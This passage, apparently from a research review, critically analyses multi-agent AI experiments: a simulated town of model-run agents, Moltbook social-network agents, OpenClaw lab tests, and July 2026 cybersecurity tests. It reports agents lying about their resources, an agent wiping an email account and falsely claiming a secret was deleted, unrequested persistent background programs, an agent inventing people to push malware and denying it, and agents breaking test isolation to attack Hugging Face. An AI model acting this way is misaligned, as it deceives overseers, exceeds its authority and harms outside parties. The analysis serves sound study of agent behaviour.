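| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Articles added to the constitution | Public posts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
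| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 | 249 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 | 281 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 or 352 | 15 | 360 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (after about four days) | 183 | 0 | 18 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (within seven days) | 2 | 0 | 12 |

The Claude agents passed twelve measures on the first day. Over the whole run they cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favour, even though the prompt told them not to vote for everything. Voting seems to have closed as soon as a proposal had enough support, which would hide some dissent, but not enough to explain so few votes against. If three agents had opposed every proposal and all nine had voted in random order, about 30% of the recorded votes would still have been against. So the agents agreed on nearly everything, or at least did not bother to object.

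Akkil and colleagues describe the first day's measures as spontaneous. One of them was a tax on inactive agents from Flora, the resource strategist. Flora's role description calls for taxes, penalties and an economy in which doing nothing is expensive, so the idea came from the role, though Flora chose the details.

Agents in the Claude town were also less honest than their crime record suggests. A language model searched all the logs for deception, and the researchers checked the messages it flagged against the record of credits. In the Claude town, they confirmed 18 messages in which an agent claimed to have no credits while it still had some, more than in any other town. Agents typically sent these pleas to several others at once, and all 29 flagged messages in that town came from about six episodes, so there were far fewer separate incidents than messages. Eleven of the 29 were part of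 experiments in which agents spread false claims to see who would believe them. The search found nothing in the Claude town before the tenth day of the log, so it would have found no deception there in a one-week run.

In the Grok town, the violence began within hours. Blackbox punched Anchor, the conflict mediator, and Anchor punched back with a message about punching complacency out of Blackbox. Anchor's role description calls complacency the enemy, so the model seems to have been acting out its role enthusiastically. About an hour after the punches, Flora threatened Anchor and stole its credits.

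The reason the Grok agents died is less clear. The Grok town had about 46 crimes a day over its four days, but the Gemini town had about the same daily rate over fifteen days and none of its agents died. Theft is more dangerous than a punch, because the thief takes everything the victim has, up to ten credits, and recharging costs credits. According to Tech Monitor, the Gemini agents were responsible for 111 arsons and 507 physical conflicts. If the Gemini town's total of 683 crimes is the sum of the three kinds, only 65 were thefts, which may have helped the agents stay alive.

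The GPT-5-mini agents cast no votes and died within a week. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, writes that they forgot to prioritise their own survival. The prompt warned them in capital letters that they would die without energy, but to stay alive they had to produce something, present it in the right place, win votes, go home and recharge. GPT-5-mini is a small model, and the agents may have died more from poor planning than from a lack of interest in surviving.

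None of the four was its developer's most capable model. They also differed in capability, although Akkil and colleagues describe them as coming from similar cost tiers. GPT-5-mini is a cut-down version of a larger model, and the Grok agents ran on a variant without a reasoning mode. The differences between towns may therefore partly reflect capability, and they are weak evidence about the companies' larger models.

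Emergence AI ran each configuration several times but shows only one run per town, which it describes as representative. It reports that the general outcome was the same each time but doesn't give the number of runs or their results. If the outcomes were that consistent, differences as large as ten survivors against none are probably real. Smaller differences could easily be noise. In Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, the computer scientist Adrian Kosowski warns against "overinterpreting single runs".

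These runs don't support two of the paper's broader conclusions. Akkil and colleagues gave each of the five towns its own label, which doesn't fit their conclusion that the outcomes cluster around a few distinct end states. They also write that each town's outcome was essentially fixed within the first week, which would make early prediction possible. In two towns it was fixed because everybody was dead by then, but in the Claude town all the confirmed deception came after the first week.

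### Exploring the tools

The researchers measured exploration by counting the buildings and tools that at least three agents had used. The count covered 117 tools and excluded criminal ones, so an agent couldn't raise the score by breaking the law.

| Town | Buildings visited by at least three agents | Tools used by at least three agents | New tools created |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed | 100% | 82.1% | 1 |
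| Gemini | 94.1% | 76.9% | 0 |
| Claude | 88.2% | 72.6% | 1 |
| Grok | 64.7% | 56.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 23.5% | 21.4% | 0 |

The building percentages are all multiples of one seventeenth, so the researchers probably counted 17 buildings. Agents in the mixed, Gemini and Claude towns would then have visited 17, 16 and 15 of them. The tool percentages correspond to 96, 90, 85, 66 and 25 tools.

Dead agents stop adding to these counts. The Grok agents had about four days and still put 66 tools into common use, so they may well have explored faster than the agents in any other town. A fair comparison would use only the first four days of every town. Anyone could make it from the released logs without running the towns again.

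The mixed town came first on both measures. Its agents may have learned from different models, or the models may simply tend to use different tools. The town had three Gemini agents and three Grok agents, so a tool that only the Gemini agents used could reach the threshold of three, and so could a tool that only the Grok agents used. The town's total could therefore exceed that of any single-model town even if no agent had picked up anything from a different model. Checking the logs could settle this too. Learning would be the better explanation if the Claude agents in the mixed town used tools that no agent in the Claude town used, and started just after a neighbour did.

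Agents could also make new tools by proposing one, winning a 70% vote, writing the code and passing a code review. The prompt encouraged them to do this if they lacked a tool they needed. Szeider's notebook agents, which had no such procedure or encouragement, never asked for more capabilities. The town's agents had both but added only two tools across all five runs: a "phase transition scanner" in the Claude town, which agents used six times, and an auditing tool in the mixed town, which they used three times.

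The procedure may have been too long, and the town's agents may have had little need for a new tool when they had not yet tried all the existing ones. The Claude agents passed 32 new constitutional articles, so they could get proposals through a vote, but they preferred to write rules.

### Which models behaved differently in mixed company

The mixed town had two Claude agents, two GPT-5-mini agents, three Grok agents and three Gemini agents. The table compares how often each model broke the rules there and in its own town, as a share of all actions.

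| Model | Characters in the mixed town | Violations there | Rate there | Rate in its own town |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | Flora, Mira, Anchor | 219 | 4.2% | 5.3% |
| Grok | Blackbox, Anvil, Genome | 10 | 0.4% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Horizon, Spark | 5 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Claude | Kade, Lovely | 3 | 0.04% | 0% |

Akkil and colleagues take these differences as evidence of "normative drift", in which an agent's behaviour moves towards the norms of the agents around it. They conclude that safety has to be a property of the whole population of agents, not just of a model. Emergence AI goes further and suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers.

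Grok's behavior changed the most. Its three agents committed 10 violations in the mixed town, but would have committed about 105 at the rate in the Grok town. Living among other models could plausibly cause this drop. In the Grok town, a punch led to another punch because the victim also ran on Grok. In the mixed town, only two of the nine other agents did, so a victim was less likely to fight back. The agents would then have influenced each other's behavior even if none adopted another's norms.

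But the two rates also cover different characters. The figure for the Grok town includes all ten, among them Anchor, who is supposed to create conflict, and Flora, who was stealing within hours. In the mixed town, Gemini ran both of those characters, while Grok ran the scientist, the capability architect and the intelligence specialist. The drop could come from living alongside other models, from the roles or from both. Comparing Grok's three characters in the mixed town (Blackbox, Anvil and Genome) with the same three in the Grok town would remove the difference in roles, and the logs should contain the data to do this.

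The Gemini result is weaker because the overall rate fell by only about a fifth, while the three Gemini agents differed from each other by far more than that. Flora broke the rules in 7.8% of its actions, Mira in 3.1% and Anchor in 0.6%. With three different characters, the Gemini rate might have risen instead of fallen. GPT-5-mini had seven violations in the two towns combined, which is too few to draw a conclusion from.

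The explanation is also too flexible. Akkil and colleagues attribute Grok's improvement to a "low-violation majority" in the mixed town, but later say the two Claude agents in the same town were exposed to a "high-violation majority". But Flora and Mira committed 216 of the 237 violations, and no other agent committed more than nine. If norms spread from the majority, the majority should have been a good influence on the Claude agents.

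### One Claude agent and an arsonist

The claim that Claude agents turned to crime in the mixed town rests on one episode. Kade, the risk researcher, broke no rules in 1,826 actions in the Claude town. In the mixed town, Flora set a series of fires that burned down the library and, twice, Kade's home. On day 10, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from Flora twice. These were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions, and Lovely, the other Claude agent, had none.

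The difference between three violations and none could be chance. Kade took most of its actions in the mixed town, so if it had been equally likely to break a rule at every step in both towns, all three violations would have occurred there about a third of the time. The three were part of one quarrel, so it is more realistic to count them as a single event, which would have occurred in the mixed town 69% of the time.

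Kade's message, which listed the fires and addressed the agent that had set them, explains the episode better than these numbers do. Nobody burned down Kade's home in the Claude town, so the two towns differed in what happened to Kade as well as in who its neighbours were. Flora's behaviour clearly influenced Kade's, but there is no sign that Kade had adopted theft as a norm, since it stole only from the arsonist. Press reports often missed this distinction. Tech Monitor, for example, reports that Claude-based agents committed intimidation and theft in the mixed town, without making clear that only one agent did so, on one occasion.

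Retaliation is still worth knowing about, and a developer who tests Claude only among other Claude agents won't see how it responds to an arsonist. Testing this doesn't require a mixed population, because Akkil and colleagues write that their platform can introduce a single malicious agent. Adding a scripted arsonist to the Claude town would show whether provocation is enough to make Claude agents retaliate. If they began stealing from innocent neighbours after watching others do it, that would be much better evidence than retaliation that norms spread between agents.

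The clearest difference between the two Kades is that the one in the mixed town took more than twice as many actions as the one in the Claude town. The mix of agents may have made it more active. The scaffold may also have called each survivor more often as other agents died, and the extra activity would then come from the continuation trigger. The paper doesn't describe how the scaffold allocated turns.

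The two Claude agents also did more constructive work. On day 12, Lovely published an analysis of 2,110 tool calls, relating how aggressive agents were to how much science they produced. It included four predictions with probabilities, to be checked later, and cited four earlier papers written in the town, one of them by Kade. Lovely also built a monument of 47 bricks to agents that had died. Akkil and colleagues call this a self-organised research programme. The prompt encouraged it by praising scientific discovery as the richest calling in town. The roles did too, since Kade was supposed to bet publicly on predictions and Lovely to preserve the town's history. But no instruction mentioned a statistical study of violence or a monument. The Claude agents on the island also built memorials, though none of their roles called for it.

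### Why the crimes stopped

In the mixed town, crimes rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behaviour may have reached saturation or that the population may have developed some restraint, and they base their claim about norms mainly on the shape of the curve. Emergence AI's blog post contains a simpler explanation, which is that the curve flattened when seven of the agents died.

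Stansberry Research's *The AI Experiment That Ended With Death* lists Flora and Mira among the seven. This investment newsletter contains some mistakes, such as saying that every company had two agents, but its list fits the other evidence. Flora and Mira had committed 91% of the violations, so their deaths alone would have nearly ended the crime wave, even if the survivors had not changed.

The same newsletter reports that three agents had already run out of energy on day 4, after a change in economic policy. It also says Flora burned down the town hall and the library the next day, and Mira set fire to the police station. If so, agents were shut out for four hours at a time from the buildings where they vote, do research and file complaints. Because tools in this town depend on location, arson takes them away from other agents. Burning down an agent's home can also kill the agent, because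 it can recharge only there.

Emergence AI argues from these results that training alone can't reliably constrain such agents, and that formally verified safety systems should become a basic layer of future AI. The company has an interest in this conclusion, since it builds agent systems for businesses and Tech Monitor quotes its chief executive, Satya Nitta, promoting an approach he calls "neuroformal". The experiment didn't test the conclusion, because none of the five towns had such a layer. The town does show on a small scale that software can make an action impossible, since agents couldn't vote from home. Removing the arson tool would also have reduced arson, but that was predictable without a fifteen-day experiment.

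### The agent that voted for its own deletion

The most widely reported event seems to contradict the survival figures. According to Emergence AI, an agent called Mira cast the decisive vote for its own removal and described this in its diary as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". The company's blog post doesn't say which town Mira lived in. All ten agents in the Gemini town were alive at the end, but Live Science's article gives the impression that the removal happened there. It tells the story of Mira and Flora, who had declared each other romantic partners and set fire to buildings, directly after giving the Gemini town's crime total.

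The confusion arises because every town had a Mira and a Flora, and both ran on Gemini in the mixed town. Tech Monitor places the vote in the mixed town and says Mira also voted to remove its partner. Only three agents survived there, which is consistent with the deletion, and the paper describes a campaign of arson in that town that matches the story. The vote therefore almost certainly took place in the mixed town, most likely in the run that the paper presents, although none of these accounts identifies the run. Live Science makes a larger error by attributing all 683 crimes to a single agent, just after attributing them to ten.

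Tech Monitor repeats the company's description of the vote as the "first recorded instance of an AI agent choosing to self-terminate". "Choosing" is fair, since Mira could have voted the other way and had strong instructions to stay alive. But an agent can't delete itself in this town. Mira's vote decided the outcome only because other agents already wanted Mira gone, and Mira had spent much of the run burning down their buildings. The prompt also encourages agents to think dramatically about such things, with a section for each agent's "soul" and a tool for adding "existential truths" to it.

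Mira's diary is poor evidence of why it voted this way, for the same reasons that the notebook agents' remarks about their feelings are poor evidence. It would be more useful to know how often Mira casts the same vote when the same situation is repeated. Emergence AI ran the mixed town several times but doesn't report whether Mira voted this way in any other run.

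## Always-on personal agents on live networks

A personal agent works for a particular person, unlike the agents in the simulated town, which had no owners. It often has access to its owner's files and email, and it keeps running while its owner is asleep or busy. Much of the evidence about what such agents do unprompted comes from OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold, and Moltbook, a social network for agents. Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, dates OpenClaw to November 2025 and Moltbook to 28 January 2026.

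### How a timer leads to an action

OpenClaw calls the model when a message arrives, but also on a timer, which its developers call the heartbeat. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, a page of its documentation, describes what happens when the timer runs out:

1. Every 30 minutes by default, the scaffold looks for a file called HEARTBEAT.md, which can hold a checklist. If the file exists but is effectively empty, the scaffold doesn't call the model.
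2. Otherwise, it sends the model a standard message to read the file and follow it strictly. The message adds, "Do not infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats."
3. The model can then use its tools, for example to check an inbox, and write an alert for the owner.
4. If nothing needs attention, the model answers with a fixed code word, and the scaffold discards the reply.

The model also reads several standing files on every call. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, lists files for the agent's persona, its operating instructions and its owner's profile, all of which the agent can edit. The persona file, SOUL.md, comes with a default disposition prompt that, according to Lewis, begins, "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." Agents can also schedule their own tasks, so in principle an agent can set its own triggers to continue working.

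The default message is almost the opposite of the one on the island, which told agents not to stop, because OpenClaw gives the agent an approved way to do nothing. *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, from Nous Research, which makes another always-on agent, goes further. It describes a "don't-invent-work guard" that tells the agent to reply briefly and stop if nothing meaningful has changed. The one exception in OpenClaw is that if the checklist file is missing altogether, the scaffold still calls the model, which "decides what to do". This is the closest OpenClaw comes to a task-free condition.

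Moltbook has its own instruction file for agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the file set a minimum of four hours between visits and suggested topics, such as "share something you helped your human with today". On each visit the agent reads a feed of posts and can post, comment or vote. The timer starts the visit, and the site's file gives the agent something to do and some of the subjects to post about.

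### What the agents posted

Moltbook's interface showed about 1.6 million registered agents on 2 February, but *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that only 20,894 of them had ever posted. Security researchers at Wiz, whom Li cites, traced the claimed 1.5 million agents to roughly 17,000 human accounts. The registration figures in the news are therefore poor evidence of how many agents were active.

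The posts that made headlines were about machine consciousness, a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism, secret languages and the end of humanity. Li searched 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from the first fourteen days for keywords on these subjects. The table compares how common the keywords were before and after a security breach forced the site offline for about two days.

| Subject | Share before shutdown | Share after restart | Posting times of the first author |
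| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "My human" | 17.2% | 4.4% | Not classified |
| Consciousness | 10.2% | 4.0% | Irregular |
| Secret languages | 0.75% | 0.48% | Not classified |
| Crustafarianism | 0.51% | 0.18% | Irregular |
| Hostility to humans | 0.43% | 0.06% | In between |

Hostility to humans was rare, even though the keywords for it included "humans are", which would also match harmless posts, such as one saying that humans are asleep. Agents wrote about their owners far more often. Some posts were practical. Lewis quotes an agent called Sara that sorted its possible actions into those it could take alone, those that needed care and those it should always refer to a person. The seventh post on the site was more like the notebook agents' essays, with an agent called Dominus asking whether it was experiencing anything when it researched a subject and updated its memory, or was "just executing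 instructions".

A few accounts produced much of the activity on the site. Four wrote 32.4% of the comments that Li had collected by 5 February, nearly all on that day. When several of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which suggests one person running a script. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) describes another dataset, in which the busiest author published 6,384 posts in 15 days, or about one every three and a half minutes. Total activity is therefore a poor measure of a typical agent's initiative. In the first-week sample that Luo and colleagues analysed, the median agent had posted twice.

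### Replies, norms and influence

The agents mostly commented without holding conversations. In Li's data, 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post instead of to another comment. When agent A commented on one of agent B's posts, B also commented on one of A's in only 1.09% of cases, compared with 20–30% reciprocity in typical human networks.

The true figure is probably higher, because Li had full comment threads for only 11.6% of all comments, and a reciprocal pair counts only if the sample includes comments in both directions. Lewis cites a study of a different dataset that found 4.1%, which is still low.

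The models may still be interested in each other. An agent that visits every few hours gets a feed of new posts, and most first contacts (85.9%) were comments on posts with fewer than ten upvotes. Unless somebody mentions the agent by name, it may never see the reply to something it wrote yesterday. In the AI Village, where every prompt includes recent chat messages, agents answered each other constantly. The feed and the hours between visits could explain much of the difference.

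*Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) reports that the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions. But an agent whose posts get many comments hasn't necessarily changed what others do.

The evidence on shared norms is mixed. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they converged on the habits of particular communities and objected when others broke them. They also posted more after receiving many upvotes, and their later posts drifted from their stated personas. However, the increase in posting may be partly due to owners who saw a popular post and encouraged their agent to write more.

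*Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which the population as a whole did not settle into shared norms. The two findings are compatible because norms could still form inside small communities.

Lai and colleagues collected 13.5 million posts and comments up to mid-June and analysed 30,076 agents that ran on a regular schedule. They converted each text into a list of numbers and measured the average distance between an agent's texts in the same week. Identical texts have a distance of 0, and two unrelated Reddit posts are about 0.89 apart. Among accounts active for at least eight weeks, the average was 0.49 for agents and 0.79 for Reddit users. The average distance between an agent's texts fell by about 0.013 a week over its first four weeks, while Reddit users showed no such decline.

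Lai and colleagues call this "semantic collapse" and report that agents also became slightly more similar to each other, but that second trend is weak. Among the 2,612 agents with at least four weeks of data, only 45% moved closer to other agents. When the researchers compared agents of different ages in the same week, the trend could have been due to chance. So a typical agent repeated itself more over time, much as the island agents did, but there is little sign that the population was becoming more alike.

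### Telling owners and agents apart

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as having no human users in the interaction loop. *When Agents Talk* (2026) argues that a Moltbook agent is more like a "programmable persona", because its owner's files determine what it believes and which topics it discusses. The two papers disagree partly because owners can direct agents in very different ways. An owner can write a post themselves and publish it through the agent's account, tell the agent to post about something now, or write standing instructions once and let the agent run on a timer.

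Li tried to detect human prompting from the timing of posts. An agent on a timer should post at regular intervals, whereas a person prompts it whenever they feel like it. The measure is the coefficient of variation,

c = σ / μ,

where μ is the average interval between an agent's posts and σ is the standard deviation of those intervals. Li counts an agent as autonomous if c is below 0.5 and as human-influenced if it is above 1. Only 9,838 of 55,932 authors had the five posts needed for the calculation. Of these, 15.3% came out as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% in between.

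But a regular timer doesn't guarantee regular posts, since an agent can visit without posting. If it posts with probability p on each visit, the number of visits from one post to the next has a mean of 1/p and a standard deviation of √(1 − p)/p, so

c = √(1 − p).

An agent with no human involvement would have to post on more than three-quarters of its visits to count as autonomous.

The shutdown causes a larger problem. An agent that posts every four hours and returns right after a 44-hour shutdown has one interval of 48 hours in its record. Li describes removing intervals shorter than a second, but doesn't mention removing those that span the shutdown.

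| Invented agent that visits every four hours without human prompting | c | Li's category |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posts on every visit | 0 | Autonomous |
| Posts on half its visits, at random | 0.71 | In between |
| Posts on a tenth of its visits, at random | 0.95 | In between |
| Posts on every visit, but 1 of its 20 intervals spans the shutdown | Over 1.5 | Human-influenced |

Even if the agent in the last row posted on every other possible visit in the fourteen days, c would stay above 1. The problem affects only agents that posted both before and after the shutdown, but it could inflate the human-influenced share considerably. In a window from 7 to 10 February, which excludes the shutdown, 39.3% of authors counted as autonomous. This isn't a corrected estimate, because short windows also hide slow changes in activity, but the result clearly depends a lot on the window.

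Li's main check on the method uses the restart, when owners had to log their agents in again. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. However, the shutdown left a long gap in the records of any of these agents that had also posted before it, which would tend to make their timing irregular regardless of who was prompting them. The paper also gives two conflicting accounts of the restart. In one, human-operated agents came back first, and in the other, timer-driven agents resumed "before human operators re-engaged".

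Two other possible signs of human involvement, promotional wording and the type of Twitter account that owned the agent, were not associated with timing. Li concludes that the signs capture different kinds of involvement, but it is at least as likely that timing doesn't measure involvement very well. Settling this would require agents whose prompting was known, which Li didn't have. Li also warns that errors may remain because the paper took less than three weeks.

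Li's best-known conclusion is that no clearly autonomous agent started any of the six viral phenomena, but only four of the agents that started them could be classified. If 15.3% of agents are autonomous, four picked at random would include no autonomous agent about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51). The decline in these subjects after the restart is also ambiguous, because "my human" declined more than consciousness or Crustafarianism, and Li attributes that phrase to the site's instructions, not to owners.

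The content of a post is not a reliable sign of human authorship either. Li considers a sophisticated early post on consciousness more consistent with human composition. But Szeider's notebook agents wrote similar things without an owner, and two copies of Claude Opus 4 in conversation nearly always turned to the subject, so at least one agent on Moltbook probably did the same. Some individual cases have better evidence of human involvement. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Li cites, traced several viral screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist.

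Lewis looks at how fast agents post rather than how regularly. The agent Dominus once published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. Lewis argues that such speed rules out human puppeteering. It does rule out a person typing the comments one by one, but an owner could still have told the agent what to discuss. Dominus wrote that its owner tells it to "figure it out" when it asks for direction, but also that they update its memory files together.

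The estimated share of human-controlled agents depends on the filter. Luo and colleagues used four signs, including low overnight posting, and flagged 8.8% of their 10,659 agents as likely human-controlled. Using Li's threshold of 1 for the coefficient of variation, they flagged 20.1%. This is far below Li's 54.8%, but Luo and colleagues included every agent with at least one post, and most of those had posted too rarely for the measure to be meaningful. They also point out that agents posted almost evenly around the clock, but this is weak evidence of automation because owners live in many time zones.

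A timing test also can't detect standing instructions. An agent whose owner tells it to "promote my coin every four hours" will look autonomous. Li's figures are best read as a rough description of who posts on a schedule, but the share of activity that owners directed remains unknown.

### How owners influence agents without dictating posts

Luo and colleagues asked whether agents resemble their owners. They compared each agent's posts with up to ten of its owner's tweets on 43 features, such as topics, sentiment and punctuation. Agents and owners were significantly correlated on 37 of them, and removing the agents flagged as human-controlled left most of these correlations intact.

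The correlations between owners' and agents' habits are small, with a median of about 0.07 and a maximum of 0.17, so knowing an owner's habits helps very little in predicting the agent's. However, ten tweets give only a noisy picture of a person, and earlier work that Luo and colleagues cite found that the same person's style on two platforms correlates at only about 0.10–0.15.

Luo and colleagues suggest that owners' habits reach agents through everyday use, because agents without a public bio also resemble their owners. But such an agent can still have a detailed SOUL.md, which outsiders can't see. They also claim that the owners' tweets came before the agents, which would rule out the agents influencing the tweets. But by their own description, they collected each owner's latest tweets on 7 February, including any written after the agent had joined. Some owners were probably tweeting about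 what their agents had just posted.

Owners who stay involved seem to affect how varied their agents' output is. Lai and colleagues surveyed 53 owners of agents whose posts were unusually different from those of other agents. Fifty had changed their agent's setup during the 30 days the survey covered, and about two-thirds made changes at least weekly. How often owners intervened did not distinguish agents with varied output from repetitive ones, but what they changed may have mattered more. Among owners who had made a change, 13 of the 33 with varied agents (39.4%) had last adjusted the model settings, tools or information sources, compared with one of the 17 others (5.9%). This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.02 by Fisher's exact test), though the survey made many such comparisons.

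One owner, whose agent ranked near the top for variety, had long conversations with it about books and culture and called this giving it "a library card". Another noticed that his agent kept responding to the same things, so he broadened the agent's subject from food affordability to finance. The researchers did not assign owners to agents, so people who like novelty may have chosen different models or prompts from the start. Owners with little time may also have ignored the survey, which had a response rate of 18.6%. Still, the interviews are consistent with what happened to agents that had only their own notes to work from, because an owner can supply subjects that neither the agent nor its memory would have produced.

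### Agents with email, chat and a shell

In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks, each on its own virtual machine with email, the chat service Discord, persistent files and a command line. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty researchers interacted with them, often trying to make them fail, so the cases show what can happen but not how often it would in ordinary use.

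The agents were surprisingly passive. They could have written a list of steps into HEARTBEAT.md and worked through it at each call, but they very rarely did. They usually asked for detailed instructions, even when an owner had told them to act autonomously, and they rarely scheduled tasks unless directed to. Scheduled tasks often failed until a software update on 10 February, but these failures don't explain why the agents seldom set any up.

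When agents did have an instruction, they could go well past what it required. One agent, told to check its email and respond when appropriate, kept answering the same messages because it had no indication of when a message was finished. Another agent, Ash, was asked to record when it had last checked a file and to watch whether the record became out of date. It started two background programs that would run forever and announced that the setup was complete. When asked about doing this for ten files, it correctly listed the dangers, such as wasted resources, but left both programs running and offered to build a larger version.

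Ash showed a limited kind of initiative here. It started permanent programs that nobody had asked for, but it did so to carry out a request. Such a program can keep running after the agent has stopped attending to it, since it needs no further calls to the model. Counting an agent's messages or tool calls would therefore miss some of the activity it started.

Agents were less prone to endless conversations than they first appeared. In an early incident, a person kept two agents talking by stepping in every few messages. The exchange seemed infinite, and the agents' owner panicked and shut one down. Shapira and colleagues then deliberately started an exchange by telling Ash and another agent, Flux, to answer each other's messages with a thought and a question. The two continued for about an hour and designed an unrequested protocol for coordinating agents. They then ended the exchange themselves,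 although Flux had scheduled a task to check for messages from Ash indefinitely. The agents in Ratliff's company, by contrast, planned their trip until the credits ran out.

The most disproportionate action began when a researcher who was not Ash's owner asked it to keep a secret and later to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it looked for alternatives, proposed resetting the whole email account as a "nuclear" option, and asked for confirmation before going ahead. The reset wiped the agent's own email setup, which its owner had to reinstall, but the message was still on the provider's server. Ash did not do this unprompted, since the researcher had pushed for deletion and approved the reset, but it suggested the drastic option and falsely reported that the secret was gone.

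### What the timer, the owner and other agents contribute

The lab agents and the Moltbook agents ran on the same scaffold with the same kind of timer, but the lab agents rarely started anything, while thousands of Moltbook agents posted regularly. The groups differed in many ways, including their models, but the most obvious difference is that Moltbook's file gave agents something to do on each visit. A timer alone seems to produce little activity when the default message allows the agent to do nothing. It mainly determines how often an agent acts on the instructions it already has.

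Those instructions come largely from people. The owner decides whether there is a checklist, connects the agent to a site, and can edit the agent's files at any time. The site's operator adds more instructions, which reach every agent that joins. Li found that only 2.46% of posts closely matched the site's suggested topics. This probably understates the site's influence, because the phrase "my human" appeared in 17.2% of content before the shutdown.

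Other agents give an agent topics and an audience, but how much they prompt it to do depends on the scaffold. On Moltbook, a comment usually waits until the recipient's next visit, if the recipient sees it at all. Ash and Flux were instructed to answer every message, so each reply led to another, and the two of them alone produced an hour of work and a new project. This difference could arise even if Ash and Flux were no more sociable than the agents on Moltbook.

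## Agents with an assigned task and a connection to real systems

The agents in *Agents of Chaos* rarely started anything without a request from a person, but once asked, they could do much more than the person wanted. In July 2026, much stronger agents went beyond their tasks in two cybersecurity tests, one by the British government and one by OpenAI, and both times acted against real organisations that had nothing to do with the test.

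### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures what an attacker could do with AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran seven models on two such networks. It gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous activity.

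AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real people or organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs (about 8%). If each run used only one model, readers can calculate the number of affected runs for each model from AISI's figures.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
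| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

If the runs were independent, the difference between Mythos and Sol would be unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.02 by Fisher's exact test). But one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. A single Mythos agent also took most of the 19 actions as part of one long effort. The ten runs may therefore reflect only a few separate decisions to go beyond the task, so the 8% is a rough figure.

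In that long effort, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it and had one of its invented people back it up. Willison (2026), a programmer who quotes AISI's technical paper, reproduces a timeline in which this took about a day and a half. The maintainer refused the code. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), which covers disclosures by two testing organisations, reports that some attempts succeeded. But AISI writes that its agents' most serious attempts failed and that it has found no resulting harm.

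The agent appears to have thought, wrongly, that the software project was connected to its challenge. If so, it may have believed it was still doing its task and the maintainer was a character in the exercise. AISI can't yet tell when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. It had not been instructed to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the intended limits. This mistake can't be the whole explanation, because in other runs agents went outside those limits even though they had what they needed.

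AISI doesn't describe any runs without internet access. Such runs would show little about what an agent is inclined to do, because it couldn't contact a maintainer even if it tried. A simulated internet with invented people would make a better comparison. Researchers could then vary whether the challenge has a solution and whether the prompt forbids contacting anyone, and count how often agents go beyond the task in each case.

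### How agents came to attack Hugging Face

Earlier in July, OpenAI had tested agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag". OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other and from the internet, but the barriers failed. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did next. Wijk and Cotra work at the AI evaluation organisation METR, and Greenblatt works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The three researchers estimate that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

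An agent typically joined in this way:

1. It had a task that nobody could solve as intended, usually because the specified weakness gave no access to the flag.
2. It looked for some other way to pass and noticed traces of other agents in a system they shared.
3. It found messages that agents had left there for each other, and began to write its own.
4. It took up work that the group was already doing, sometimes because another agent had assigned it.

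The main message board started on 8 July, when an agent asked for ideas after concluding that its task was impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" when it found the board.

Agents targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they thought it might hold records of earlier attempts at such tasks. On 11 July, one agent found a way to get data out of the company's systems, and a second agent confirmed it on the board. The share of agents on the board that joined the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%, with about 700 taking part in total. The agents generally recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

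The 90% figure is for the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and some of them took part only briefly. About 500 of the 1,200 agents on the board never joined the attack, but at most about 50 of those were among the 533. Most of the 500 had probably stopped running before the attack began or arrived too late.

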